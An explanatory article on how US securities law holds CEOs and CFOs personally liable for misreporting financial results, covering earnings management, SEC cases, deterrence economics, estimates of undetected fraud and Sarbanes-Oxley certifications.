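# Personal legal liability as a deterrent to executive misreporting

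## Executive misreporting and the laws that reach individuals

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must publish financial statements every quarter and every year, and investors price the shares largely on those figures. The chief executive officer (CEO) and the chief financial officer (CFO) are responsible for the statements. Their pay and the value of their shares usually rise with reported results, which gives them a reason to overstate earnings. Misreporting means giving investors false or misleading financial figures or statements, whether knowingly or carelessly. United States law, the only law considered here, punishes the company for misreporting and also exposes executives personally to prison, fines, bans from office, loss of pay and private lawsuits.

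### How an executive can misstate results

A hypothetical manufacturer pays its CFO a $300,000 bonus if annual profit reaches $10 million. On 31 December profit stands at $9.8 million. The company holds a firm order worth $1.5 million for goods that cost $1.1 million to make, but the goods won't leave the warehouse until 9 January, so the sale belongs to January. If the CFO books it in December anyway, revenue rises by $1.5 million, costs rise by $1.1 million, and profit reaches $10.2 million, which triggers the bonus. The customer and the order are real, but the next year starts $0.4 million short, and a CFO who wants the next bonus has to make up that amount.

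In December 2013 David Pruitt, the finance chief of a division of the defence contractor L3 Technologies that maintained aircraft for the U.S. Army, had a subordinate create 63 invoices in the company's accounting system and told him not to send them through the Army's billing system. The Army had not yet agreed to pay. The U.S. securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in *In the Matter of David Pruitt, CPA* (2019) that the division had booked $15.45 million in revenue too early. L3 later recovered $30 million from the Army on the contract, some of it for the same items, so part of the revenue was valid but recorded too soon. The SEC had earlier alleged, in *Executives Charged in Connection With Accounting Failures at Government Contractor* (2017), that the extra revenue pushed the division just over its target for management bonuses. The 2019 findings, which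 Pruitt neither admitted nor denied, do not include that allegation.

Pressure to report higher revenue tends to show at the end of a reporting period. The SEC alleged that Revolution Lighting's CEO and CFO spent nearly four years pressing staff to record expected future sales as current "bill and hold" sales (goods sold but still in the seller's warehouse) whenever quarterly revenue was running short. The SEC (2020) found that executives at Super Micro Computer, a server maker, pushed employees to maximise end-of-quarter revenue without adequate controls, and that the company recognised revenue too early as a result.

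The CFO in the example could close the same $0.2 million gap in other ways, and the law treats them quite differently. If a clerk misreads a shipping date and books the January sale in December, the accounts contain an error. The profit figure is just as wrong, but nobody intended it. The company corrects the mistake, and if it is large enough to matter, does so through a restatement (a correction of published financial statements).

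Or suppose customers owe the company $20 million, and the CFO cuts the share that the company expects never to collect from 4 percent to 2.5 percent. Profit rises by $300,000, to $10.1 million. Accounting rules require such estimates and leave room for judgement, so a CFO with some evidence that customers have become more reliable may lawfully choose the optimistic end of the range. A CFO who still believes in 4 percent and writes 2.5 percent to mislead investors commits fraud. An outsider sees the same number in both cases, which is one reason fraud is hard to prove.

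Researchers call this accrual earnings management, which means shifting reported profit through accounting estimates and timing without changing the business itself. Real earnings management means changing business decisions to hit the target. The CFO might offer the customer a $150,000 discount to take delivery in December. The sale is genuine and profit comes to $10.05 million, but the company has given up $150,000 to change the date of the sale. Cutting research or putting off maintenance works the same way. Real earnings management usually doesn't break securities law unless the company misleads investors about it, though shareholders may lose more from it than from a modest accounting trick. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) offered evidence that firms use such methods to avoid reporting a loss. Earlier researchers had noticed a break in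 the distribution of company profits at zero, with unusually few small losses, but others doubt that manipulation explains it.

How common misreporting appears to be depends heavily on how one asks. Herbold (2025), in *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation*, reports a survey by Alex Vandenberg, Nicole Cade and Joshua Gunn that asked senior executives at large U.S. companies about the years 2018 to 2023. Nearly 27 percent said that their company had manipulated earnings at least once. The most common method was real earnings management (18 percent), followed by vague or buried disclosure (8.8 percent), accrual manipulation (6.6 percent) and deliberate withholding of material facts (3.9 percent), while no one admitted to accounting fraud.

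The researchers then ran a list experiment. They gave some executives, picked at random, a list of harmless statements and gave the rest the same list with a sensitive statement added. Each executive reported only how many statements were true. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of executives for whom the sensitive statement is true, without requiring anyone to confess. The estimates were 12.4 percent for fraud and 29.9 percent for real earnings management. List experiments are noisy, even with the nearly 1,000 responses the researchers had, so the fraud figure is rough, but the zero from the direct question is still clearly very weak evidence.

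### Why a penalty on the company may miss the person who decides

Suppose the SEC discovers the January sale and fines the manufacturer $2 million, and the CFO owns 0.5 percent of the shares. The CFO's part of the fine is $10,000, against a bonus of $300,000. The other shareholders bear the remaining $1.99 million, and those who bought at the inflated price also overpaid for their shares. Even if the fine is certain, a CFO who keeps the job and the bonus comes out ahead, and one who also sold shares while the price was high gains even more.

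When the SEC asked Congress in 1989 for general power to fine companies, it noted its concern that shareholders who were already victims of the violation would end up paying. The SEC (2006) later issued a statement on when to impose such penalties. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New SEC framework for imposition of financial penalties on corporations*, a fine was most likely where the company had gained from the violation and least likely where its current shareholders were the main victims. Another law firm, Buchalter (2026), writes that the statement was largely dormant for years but is now back in force, and that SEC officials are turning from large company penalties to individuals.

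Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, and Better Markets, which campaigns for tougher financial regulation, are in unusual agreement, making much the same complaint about settlements in which regulators name no individual. Atkins wrote with Bradley Bondi in 2008 that "Corporations do not act; individuals do," a line Better Markets (2025) quotes in its report. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on the Role of Economic Analysis* (Atkins, 2026) calls economic scrutiny of company penalties an imperative, whereas some earlier commissions had treated it as optional.

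Company penalties do affect managers, because a fine gives directors a reason to pay for better controls and to dismiss or cut the pay of the people responsible. L3 paid $1.6 million and took back the bonus of Mark Wentlent, the president of Pruitt's division. But such discipline depends on a board that is willing to punish its own executives, and it can come long after they have sold their shares. These limits explain the interest in sanctions that fall on executives directly.

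### What the executive must have known

Most of those sanctions depend on the executive's state of mind. The central term is scienter, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980) as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud." The Court expressly left open whether reckless behaviour could also count. Most federal appeals courts accept that it can, but they require an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors that the executive either knew of or must have known of because it was so obvious. Negligence, a much lesser fault, is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken.

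In the example, a CFO who knows that the goods are still in the warehouse has scienter. A CFO who receives a written warning that the December shipments look impossible, and approves the accounts without asking anyone, is probably reckless. A CFO who receives no warning but skips a check that careful finance officers make is negligent.

*Aaron* concerned a manager at a brokerage firm. A lawyer telephoned him twice to say that two of his salesmen were promoting a lawn-care company's shares with false statements, and he did almost nothing to stop them. The Court had to decide whether the SEC must prove scienter (intent to deceive) to win an injunction, or only negligence. It based its answer on the wording of each provision. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids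 any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". Both phrases imply intent, so the SEC must prove scienter. But section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money by means of an untrue statement, and section 17(a)(3) forbids conduct that operates as a fraud on the buyer. Those clauses concern the effect on investors, so negligence is enough. They apply only to the offer or sale of securities, but this limit matters less than it might seem because companies often issue securities and executives often sell their own shares.

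The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that investors who sue under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, must show more than negligence.

| Route | Who brings the case | State of mind | What the executive can face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Justice Department | Knowing or willful wrongdoing, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Prison and fines |
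| SEC civil action | SEC | Scienter under section 10(b), Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1); negligence under section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Fines, disgorgement (giving up the profit made from a violation), a ban from serving as an officer or director, an order against further violations |
| Recovery of pay | SEC, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act; the company, under rules that the Dodd-Frank Act required | No personal fault needed. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a restatement that results from misconduct, not necessarily the executive's own; Dodd-Frank requires only a restatement | Return of bonuses and other incentive pay; under Sarbanes-Oxley, also profits from share sales |
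| Private class action | Investors who traded at the distorted price | Scienter under Rule 10b-5; less for some claims over share offerings | Damages, nearly always through a settlement |

A recent case at Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a large food processor, involved several of these routes at once. ADM had told investors that its small Nutrition segment would increase operating profit by 15 to 20 percent a year, and it tied part of its bonus and share awards to that growth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), when Nutrition fell short, executives used rebates and price changes to move profit into it from other segments, while ADM assured investors that its segments traded with each other at roughly market prices. In 2021, a $20.7 million rebate raised Nutrition's growth from 17 percent to the 20 percent target.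 ADM's shares fell 24 percent on the first trading day after it disclosed an internal investigation in January 2024.

The company and two of the officers settled without admitting or denying the findings. Macciocchi, who ran Nutrition, was charged under the provisions that require scienter. He paid a $125,000 penalty and $330,000 in disgorgement, plus interest, and accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director. Young, the former CFO of ADM, faced only negligence charges under section 17(a)(2) and (3), along with charges of causing ADM's reporting failures. He paid a $75,000 penalty and received no ban. His total was still higher, about $651,000 against Macciocchi's $529,000, because he gave up $450,000 in disgorgement, which is based on the money a person made rather than the degree of blame. ADM itself paid $40 million, roughly 34 times what the two men paid together.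 The money goes into a fund for harmed investors, so ADM's current shareholders are compensating earlier ones, some of whom still own shares.

The third officer, Vikram Luthar, did not settle that day. The SEC (2026) sued him in federal court, alleging fraud and seeking a ban, penalties and the return of pay under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. ADM said that the Justice Department had closed its criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ADM to Pay $40 Million to Settle SEC Accounting Fraud Probe* (2026).

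### How Congress built the system

Congress passed the two oldest statutes in response to the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs what a company tells investors when it sells them securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading, requires regular reports and created the SEC. Neither statute expressly lets investors sue under section 10(b) of the 1934 Act, but the courts inferred that right. For decades the SEC relied mainly on injunctions, until the Remedies Act of 1990 let it seek money penalties from individuals and companies for a wide range of violations. In 1995, after companies complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped, Congress restricted private suits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act required plaintiffs to set out at the start facts that strongly suggest scienter.

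Enron, an energy trader that had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet partnerships, collapsed in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company that had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments, followed in July 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of its bankruptcy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002) shows how much the criminal law changed. Until then the main federal criminal code had no specific crime of securities fraud, and prosecutors often relied on mail and wire fraud, which carried a maximum of five years in prison. The Act raised that maximum to 20 years and created a securities fraud offence that carries up to 25. It also doubled the maximum prison term for criminal violations of the 1934 Act, from 10 years to 20, and raised the top fine for an individual from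 $1 million to $5 million. CEOs and CFOs now had to certify their companies' reports and could go to prison for a knowingly false certification, and the SEC could reclaim their pay after some restatements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, told the SEC to make listed companies recover excess incentive pay after a restatement, even from executives who had done nothing wrong. The SEC did not adopt the rule until 2022.

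## The deterrence calculation and the chance of being caught

Economists judge a threat by the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the person will bear it. A maximum sentence of 25 years therefore does little to deter a CFO who is confident that nobody will check the December shipments, nor does a $10 million fine if an insurer will pay it. Statutes set the maximum penalties, but the chance of bearing one depends partly on how much misreporting stays hidden, which researchers can estimate only indirectly.

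### Becker's model of crime

Much of the economic work on deterrence starts from the model in Gary Becker's 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (roughly, satisfaction weighted by the odds) than any other use of the same time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

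Suppose an offence brings income Y, with a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f in money. Its expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. Raising either p or f lowers the total, so either should reduce the number of offences. Becker measures prison in money too, as the earnings a prisoner forgoes plus the value he puts on his lost freedom. The same sentence therefore generally costs a highly paid executive more than it costs a clerk.

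Becker asked how much a society should spend on enforcement. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine merely moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders cared only about the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. Becker noted, however, that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

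### The same sum for an executive

An executive's decision needs a few more terms, because investigators can find false figures without anyone punishing the person responsible, and because others may pay the fine. In a simple version, the executive misreports if

G > p × q × [(1 − i) × M + N]

G is the executive's personal gain, p is the chance that the misreporting comes to light, and q is the chance that the executive then faces a personal sanction. M is the money penalty, and i is the share of it that others pay, usually through insurance that the company buys. N is the value to the executive of avoiding prison and a ban from office.

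In a hypothetical case, G is $2 million, p is one third, q is 0.3, M is $10 million and N is $8 million. The chance of a personal sanction is therefore one in ten. An executive who would pay the whole fine faces an expected sanction of $1.8 million, slightly less than the gain from misreporting. If insurance covers 90 percent of the fine, the expected sanction falls to $0.9 million. The table shows the effect of doubling one term while holding the others constant.

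| Change | Expected sanction, no insurance | Expected sanction, 90 percent of the fine insured |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Chance of detection (p) doubles | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Fine (M) doubles | $2.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Cost of prison and bans (N) doubles | $2.6 million | $1.7 million |

Each of these changes alone deters the uninsured executive but not the insured one. Doubling the fine adds only $100,000 to the insured executive's expected sanction, since the insurer pays most of the increase. Better detection alone would deter the insured executive only if the chance of being caught exceeded 74 percent, compared with 37 percent for the uninsured executive.

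Fines also have a ceiling, because nobody can pay more than they own. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant who has too little money to pay what a court orders. If the uninsured executive has only $6 million, a $10 million fine is in effect a $6 million fine. The expected sanction drops from $1.8 million to $1.4 million, and raising the fine to $100 million would not increase it. The amount an executive can pay may also fall when misconduct comes to light, because executives often hold much of their wealth in company shares, which can plunge at that point, as ADM's did.

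Prison and bans still threaten an executive who has run out of money, which is one argument for using them, although the public has to pay for prisons. But fines are sometimes low for reasons other than an executive's limited wealth. ADM's former CFO paid a $75,000 penalty on negligence charges and could probably have paid more.

### Estimating fraud that nobody found

Suppose investigators expose 3 percent of companies in a given year. It could be that 3 percent cheated and all of them were caught, that 10 percent cheated and 30 percent of those were caught, or that 60 percent cheated and 5 percent of those were caught. The list of exposed companies would look the same in each case, so researchers cannot estimate the detection rate, p, from the list without an outside assumption.

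*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate the chance of being caught. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed companies. After Enron's fall, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had unusual reason to examine the clients' accounts. The paper counts only misconduct that began before December 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to deter it, and that surfaced by the end of 2003. It compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million.

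Dyck and colleagues estimate p by dividing the rate at which misconduct surfaced at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients. If those rates were 3 percent and 9 percent, for example, and both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny would find a third of what the intense scrutiny of former Andersen clients found. p would be one third if the intense scrutiny found everything and lower if it missed some cases, so they treat their figures as upper bounds.

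The actual ratios were 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restatements, 0.47 for securities class actions and 0.52 for the notices that the SEC publishes about its accounting cases. Dyck and colleagues trust the figures for auditor-exposed frauds and restatements most, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounts but not, for example, undisclosed price fixing. Combining those two gives their best estimate, 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In the invented case above, the uninsured executive's expected sanction ranges from $1.3 million to $2.4 million across that interval. The gain is $2 million, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the threat deters the uninsured executive, but the insured executive misreports at every value in the interval.

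The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of that. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found almost no gap between the groups in restatements or SEC notices. The ratio for class actions was still 0.63, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the gap.

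It is less clear that 0.33 is an upper bound. A nervous new auditor may have demanded restatements over judgement calls that auditors would have let pass in a calmer year. Such cases would inflate the estimate of hidden misconduct and make p look too low. The figure for auditor-exposed frauds is also based on only 21 cases. All the misconduct began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so p may have changed since.

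Dividing the observed rate of misconduct by p, the chance of being caught, gives an estimate of the total rate. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 percent were committing one, including those never caught. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The same calculation gives 41 percent for accounting violations more serious than clerical errors, but many of those violations may not have mattered much.

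One estimate, based on existing figures for the losses from each fraud, puts the annual cost of fraud at 1.6 percent of the value of all U.S. public companies' shares. On that estimate, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cover its compliance costs if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10 percent to 9 percent. A law could therefore be worthwhile even if it failed to deter most fraud.

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, estimated a much lower p. (GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, are the U.S. accounting rules.) She modeled a CEO who can raise the share price by misstating earnings but loses wealth if the misstatement is discovered. She fitted the model to data on restatements and used it to estimate undetected misstatements as well. She put the chance of detection over five years at 13.9 percent. The average misstatement, if detected,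 costs the CEO 8.5 percent of retirement wealth, so the expected loss is only about 1.2 percent of that wealth. The model implies that 60 percent of CEOs misstate earnings at least once. With her p, the expected sanction in the invented case is about $0.75 million even without insurance.

Her estimate of the chance of detection fell from 9 percent in her thesis, *Measuring intentional manipulation* (2012), to 6 percent in a 2014 draft listed on Chicago Booth's *Faculty & Research* page. Her results probably differ from those of Dyck and colleagues partly because she includes intentional misstatements that may be quite small, which are presumably easier to hide.

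*A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) studies 25,889 annual records of profitable U.S. companies from 2004 to 2010, of which only 0.5 percent had led to an SEC accounting notice. It explicitly assumes that the SEC discovers 30 percent of misconduct on average, and more at companies that are often in the news or in industries where whistleblowers can earn a reward. Under those assumptions, no more than 15 percent of companies engaged in accounting misconduct. Because the 30 percent is an assumption, it does not independently support the similar figure from the Andersen study.

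Hahn and colleagues also compared their method with a rival on simulated data, where they knew the true rate of cheating. The rival method, which assumed equations for cheating and detection, was more accurate than theirs when the equations were right but badly wrong when they were not. The same caution applies to Zakolyukina's model. Hahn and colleagues write that "there is only so much information in the available data", and the rest has to come from assumptions about surveillance.

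The chance of being caught, p, also depends on who might detect the fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large U.S. companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not depend mainly on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. An executive estimating p should therefore consider employees who have seen the relevant records, such as a shipping clerk, as well as the SEC.

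The chance of being caught, p, can also change. *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) presents a model in which detection effort adjusts to the severity of fraud. If a new law reduces fraud, the people watching for it may relax, which weakens the law's effect.

### What happens to the people responsible

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department identified as responsible for financial misrepresentation in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and most of them were fired. Managers were more likely to be fired when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. They also lost money through SEC fines, losses on their shares in the company and limits on their future employment. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties,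 including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

These penalties are heavy, but the percentages do not measure q, because everyone in the sample had already faced an enforcement action. The sample excludes executives whose companies restated their accounts but never heard from the SEC, so the study overstates the risk that follows detection.

Dyck and colleagues cite an average of 54 SEC accounting notices and 220 securities class actions a year between 2001 and 2014, or about one notice for every four class actions. Many class actions are weak or have nothing to do with accounting, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how often the authorities act on detected misreporting. If the authorities acted in a quarter of detected cases, and 28 percent of the executives they named faced criminal penalties, an executive's chance of criminal punishment after detection would be only 7 percent.

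The formula leaves out the cost of these job losses, since a board can dismiss an executive without any legal sanction. Suppose exposure alone would cost the executive in the invented case $3 million in future pay. With p at one third, that adds $1 million to the expected cost, whatever q is. The uninsured executive now faces an expected cost of $2.8 million, which exceeds the $2 million gain and gives a reason to stop. The insured executive faces $1.9 million, just short of the gain.

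The consequences of misreporting may also have become milder since most of these cases. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, reports that enforcement priorities shifted after 2003 in a way that eased the consequences. Its account describes research by Rajgopal, Amiram and Huang on 237 cases of misconduct from 2003 to 2015.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

A government can raise the expected sanction by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. In the executive's formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling both M and N. Many judges, however, believe that catching offenders matters more. Becker quotes one British lord's remark that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment."

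Becker showed that whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million both carry an average loss of $1 million. Offenders who dislike risk fear the possible $10 million loss more, so severity deters them more. Those who enjoy risk would rather take the 10 percent chance, so certainty deters them more. Becker concluded that if certainty does matter more, offenders must on balance like risk.

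Becker cited studies of seven felonies across U.S. states, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. The felonies ranged from murder to car theft but did not include fraud, so the studies are weak evidence about executives. Zakolyukina's 2014 draft, listed by Chicago Booth, assumes a manager who dislikes risk. By Becker's reasoning, such a manager would respond more to the severity of punishment than to the probability of conviction.

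Executives may still respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, for reasons unrelated to their taste for risk. Better detection makes prison, bans, fines and dismissal all more likely, whereas a larger fine may be paid by an insurer or exceed what the executive owns. Harsher punishment could also lower the chance of being punished, if it makes juries reluctant to convict.

Delay also weakens deterrence. Pruitt's subordinate created the unsent invoices in 2013, and the SEC issued its findings in 2019. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised the maximum prison term for violating the 1934 Act from 10 to 20 years, but the added years would begin only after the first ten had been served, more than a decade after the false entry. An executive who cares mainly about this year's bonus will give those years little weight.

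### Whether executives really weigh the penalty

Few executives who misreport can have worked out p and q, but Becker's model requires only that people misreport less when doing so becomes more dangerous. A common objection is that people under pressure to meet a target do not weigh legal penalties at all. Becker expected this objection and wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". The economist Ehrlich likewise argued that people who willfully break even the gravest laws can still make self-serving choices. Interviews with convicted executives cannot settle whether people weigh penalties, because they leave out everyone whom the threat stopped.

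The model fits less well when misstatements start small, because fear of punishment for the first false entry can give an executive a reason to make another. After booking the January sale early, the manufacturer's CFO starts the next year $0.4 million short. If the business again earns $9.8 million, the CFO has to bring forward $0.6 million to reach the $10 million target, and $0.8 million the year after that. Stopping would cause a sudden drop in reported profit, which might lead someone to discover the earlier entries.

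Getting away with fraud can also make an executive willing to commit frauds that once looked too risky. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) finds that extreme cases are relatively common among detected frauds, and explains this with a model in which a manager does not know how good the monitor is and thinks less of it after each fraud it misses. Suppose a CFO thinks the auditor is equally likely to be good, with a 50 percent chance of catching a fraud each year, or poor, with a 10 percent chance. The CFO's estimate of p starts at 30 percent, then falls to 24 percent after one year without detection and 19 percent after two, even if the auditor is good.

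Some evidence suggests that many executives hold back even when detection is unlikely. Until 2005, few outsiders understood that companies were backdating stock options, which means officially dating an award to a past day when the share price was low. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that at 12 percent of companies between 1996 and 2005, CEOs or directors received options on the day of the month when the price was lowest. Some of those dates may have been luck. If executives cared only about the gain and the legal risk, one might expect far more than 12 percent, unless the gains were usually too small to bother with.

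A legal threat can also influence people who never think about it. An accountant trained to wait for shipment before recording a sale may never consider recording it early, and the law helped shape that training. Company lawyers and compliance staff do think about penalties, and they set up routines to avoid them, such as requiring a second signature on late entries or checking shipping records at the end of the quarter. Pruitt needed a subordinate to create his 63 invoices. Even if a boss never thinks about prison, a subordinate who fears personal liability can refuse to take part.

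If deterrence works mainly in this way, a new penalty should reduce misreporting gradually, as companies rewrite their procedures and retrain their staff. Its effect would also depend on whether those staff can say no, and many of them report to the executives whose figures they check.

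## What CEOs and CFOs certify and how the duty is enforced

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the CEO and CFO personally responsible for the procedures meant to catch false entries. Every quarter they sign statements about the company's report and the controls behind it. Officers had to sign reports before 2002, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice, their signatures did not attest that the contents were accurate. In June 2002 the SEC proposed a certification rule, then ordered the top officers of the 947 largest companies to certify their latest reports. At the end of July, Congress extended the duty to every company that files periodic reports.

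Officers sign two certificates because Congress wrote two overlapping provisions. A committee of the American Bar Association (2003) traced their history. The Senate's banking committee drafted section 302, which the SEC enforces, and Senators Joseph Biden and Orrin Hatch added section 906, a criminal provision, on the Senate floor. The legislators who merged the House and Senate bills rewrote section 302 in detail but did not make section 906 consistent with it, and left no report explaining why.

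### The section 302 certificate, clause by clause

The SEC implemented section 302 through Rule 13a-14. Its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) fixed the wording of the certificate and forbade officers to change it, even in ways that seem trivial. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) bars officers from having someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

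The officer first states that he or she has reviewed the report. This statement is unqualified, so an officer who signs without reading the report has certified something false even if every figure is right. In an early case, the SEC sued Kushner, the CEO of a small company called CKP, over an annual report filed on 20 May. The auditors had warned him about misstatements in it earlier that day. According to the complaint, quoted in Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, the certification rule required him to review the report and take reasonable steps to check its accuracy before signing.

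The officer then makes two statements about accuracy, both limited to what the officer knows. The first is that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one important enough to matter to a reasonable investor) and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. The second is that the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present" the company's condition, results and cash flows. The SEC left generally accepted accounting principles out of this statement because it considers fair presentation a broader standard. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's CFO could follow the accounting rules exactly when recording sales to customers who accepted a discount to take delivery early. But if those discounts produced much of the quarter's growth and the report attributed that growth to rising demand, the CFO could not safely certify the report.

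The officers also state that they are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", its system for gathering the information that investors must receive and passing it to management in time. They state that they have designed the system so that material information reaches them, evaluated how well it works, and published their conclusions. The original rule required an evaluation within the 90 days before filing, and the current one requires it as of the end of each quarter. The words "based on my knowledge" do not limit the officers' statements about controls, which describe what they themselves have done.

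Finally, the officers state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting, and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by management or by employees with a significant role in those controls. This includes a controller padding travel claims by $900, even though the amount is too small to matter to investors. A CFO who is falsifying the accounts must therefore disclose the fraud, refuse to sign, or make another false statement by signing.

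The clauses on controls can support a case even when nobody has shown that the accounts are wrong. In 2014 the SEC charged the CEO and former CFO of QSGI, a small computer equipment company, with misleading auditors and investors about its internal controls. Dykema's *CEOs and CFOs Beware* (2014) noted that the case involved neither a restatement nor an allegation of accounting fraud.

### The criminal certificate

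The section 906 certificate is much shorter. In it, the officers state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting provisions of the 1934 Act and fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The report's accuracy, the controls, and disclosures to the auditors | The report's compliance with the law and its fair presentation |
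| Officer's knowledge | Limits the two statements on accuracy | Does not limit the certificate, but is an element of the crime |
| Main enforcer | SEC | Justice Department |
| Maximum penalty | Civil sanctions; criminal penalties under the 1934 Act for a willful violation | 10 years and $1 million if knowing; 20 years and $5 million if willful |

Only the statement on fair presentation contains the word "material". Under a literal reading, a CFO commits a crime by certifying that a report "fully complies" while knowing that it breaks a minor formatting rule. In Business Crimes Bulletin's *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, three lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis doubted that prosecutors would bring such a case or that courts would accept it. The bar association's committee was more worried about private lawsuits. It asked the SEC to let companies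 submit the certificate confidentially, so that investors could not use its unqualified wording against the people who signed it. The SEC made the certificate public anyway, as an exhibit to the report.

The two levels of punishment are harder to interpret. In other criminal cases the U.S. Supreme Court has usually taken "knowingly" to mean that the defendant knew the facts, and "willfully" to mean that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. For example, someone who knowingly sells guns without a licence acts willfully only if he also knows that the sales are illegal. On this reading, section 906 would allow up to 10 years in prison for a CFO who certifies December's figures knowing that they include a January sale, and up to 20 if the CFO also knows that certifying them is illegal.

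Even the lesser crime requires the officer to know that the report "does not comport with all the requirements" of the section. An officer who knows that already knows that the certificate is unlawful, so it is hard to see what "willfully" adds to the greater crime. Walpin's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute* also cites a food stamp case in which the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" itself required knowledge that the conduct was unauthorised or illegal. Walpin predicted that the same facts would nearly always support both charges, and that prosecutors would offer the 10-year maximum to defendants who pleaded guilty or cooperated and keep the 20-year maximum for those who went to trial.

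### Refusing to sign

The U.S. Code (2022) gives section 906 the heading "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but the penalties in the text apply only to officers who certify falsely. An executive who knows that the accounts are false might therefore prefer to sign nothing, since that looks safer on the face of the text.

Biden, the section's main sponsor, asked the Justice Department whether that was so, and later placed its answer in the Congressional Record (Biden, 2003, *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*). The department reasoned that section 906 requires a certificate, that another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act treats any breach of that Act as a breach of the 1934 Act, and that a willful breach of the 1934 Act is a crime. Its letter cited the 1934 Act's old maximum penalty, which Congress had raised five months earlier.

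The letter is an opinion from prosecutors and does not bind any court. The bar association's committee argued that Biden's explanations of the section carried no legal weight either, because he gave them nine months after Congress passed the section. But an officer who refuses to sign can hardly keep it secret, and a CFO who refuses will have to explain why to the board. The SEC considered a report without the certificate incomplete and therefore a violation of the 1934 Act. The committee warned that a company could lose its right to use a shorter form for selling new securities even if the certificate was only late.

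### What the signature adds to fraud law

Certification created few new grounds for suing anyone. Officers who signed reports were already liable for them, and the SEC could already pursue people who committed fraud or helped others commit it. Congress wanted to make it harder for a chief executive to claim that subordinates had hidden the problem. In the expected-sanction formula, this would raise q, the chance of a personal sanction after detection.

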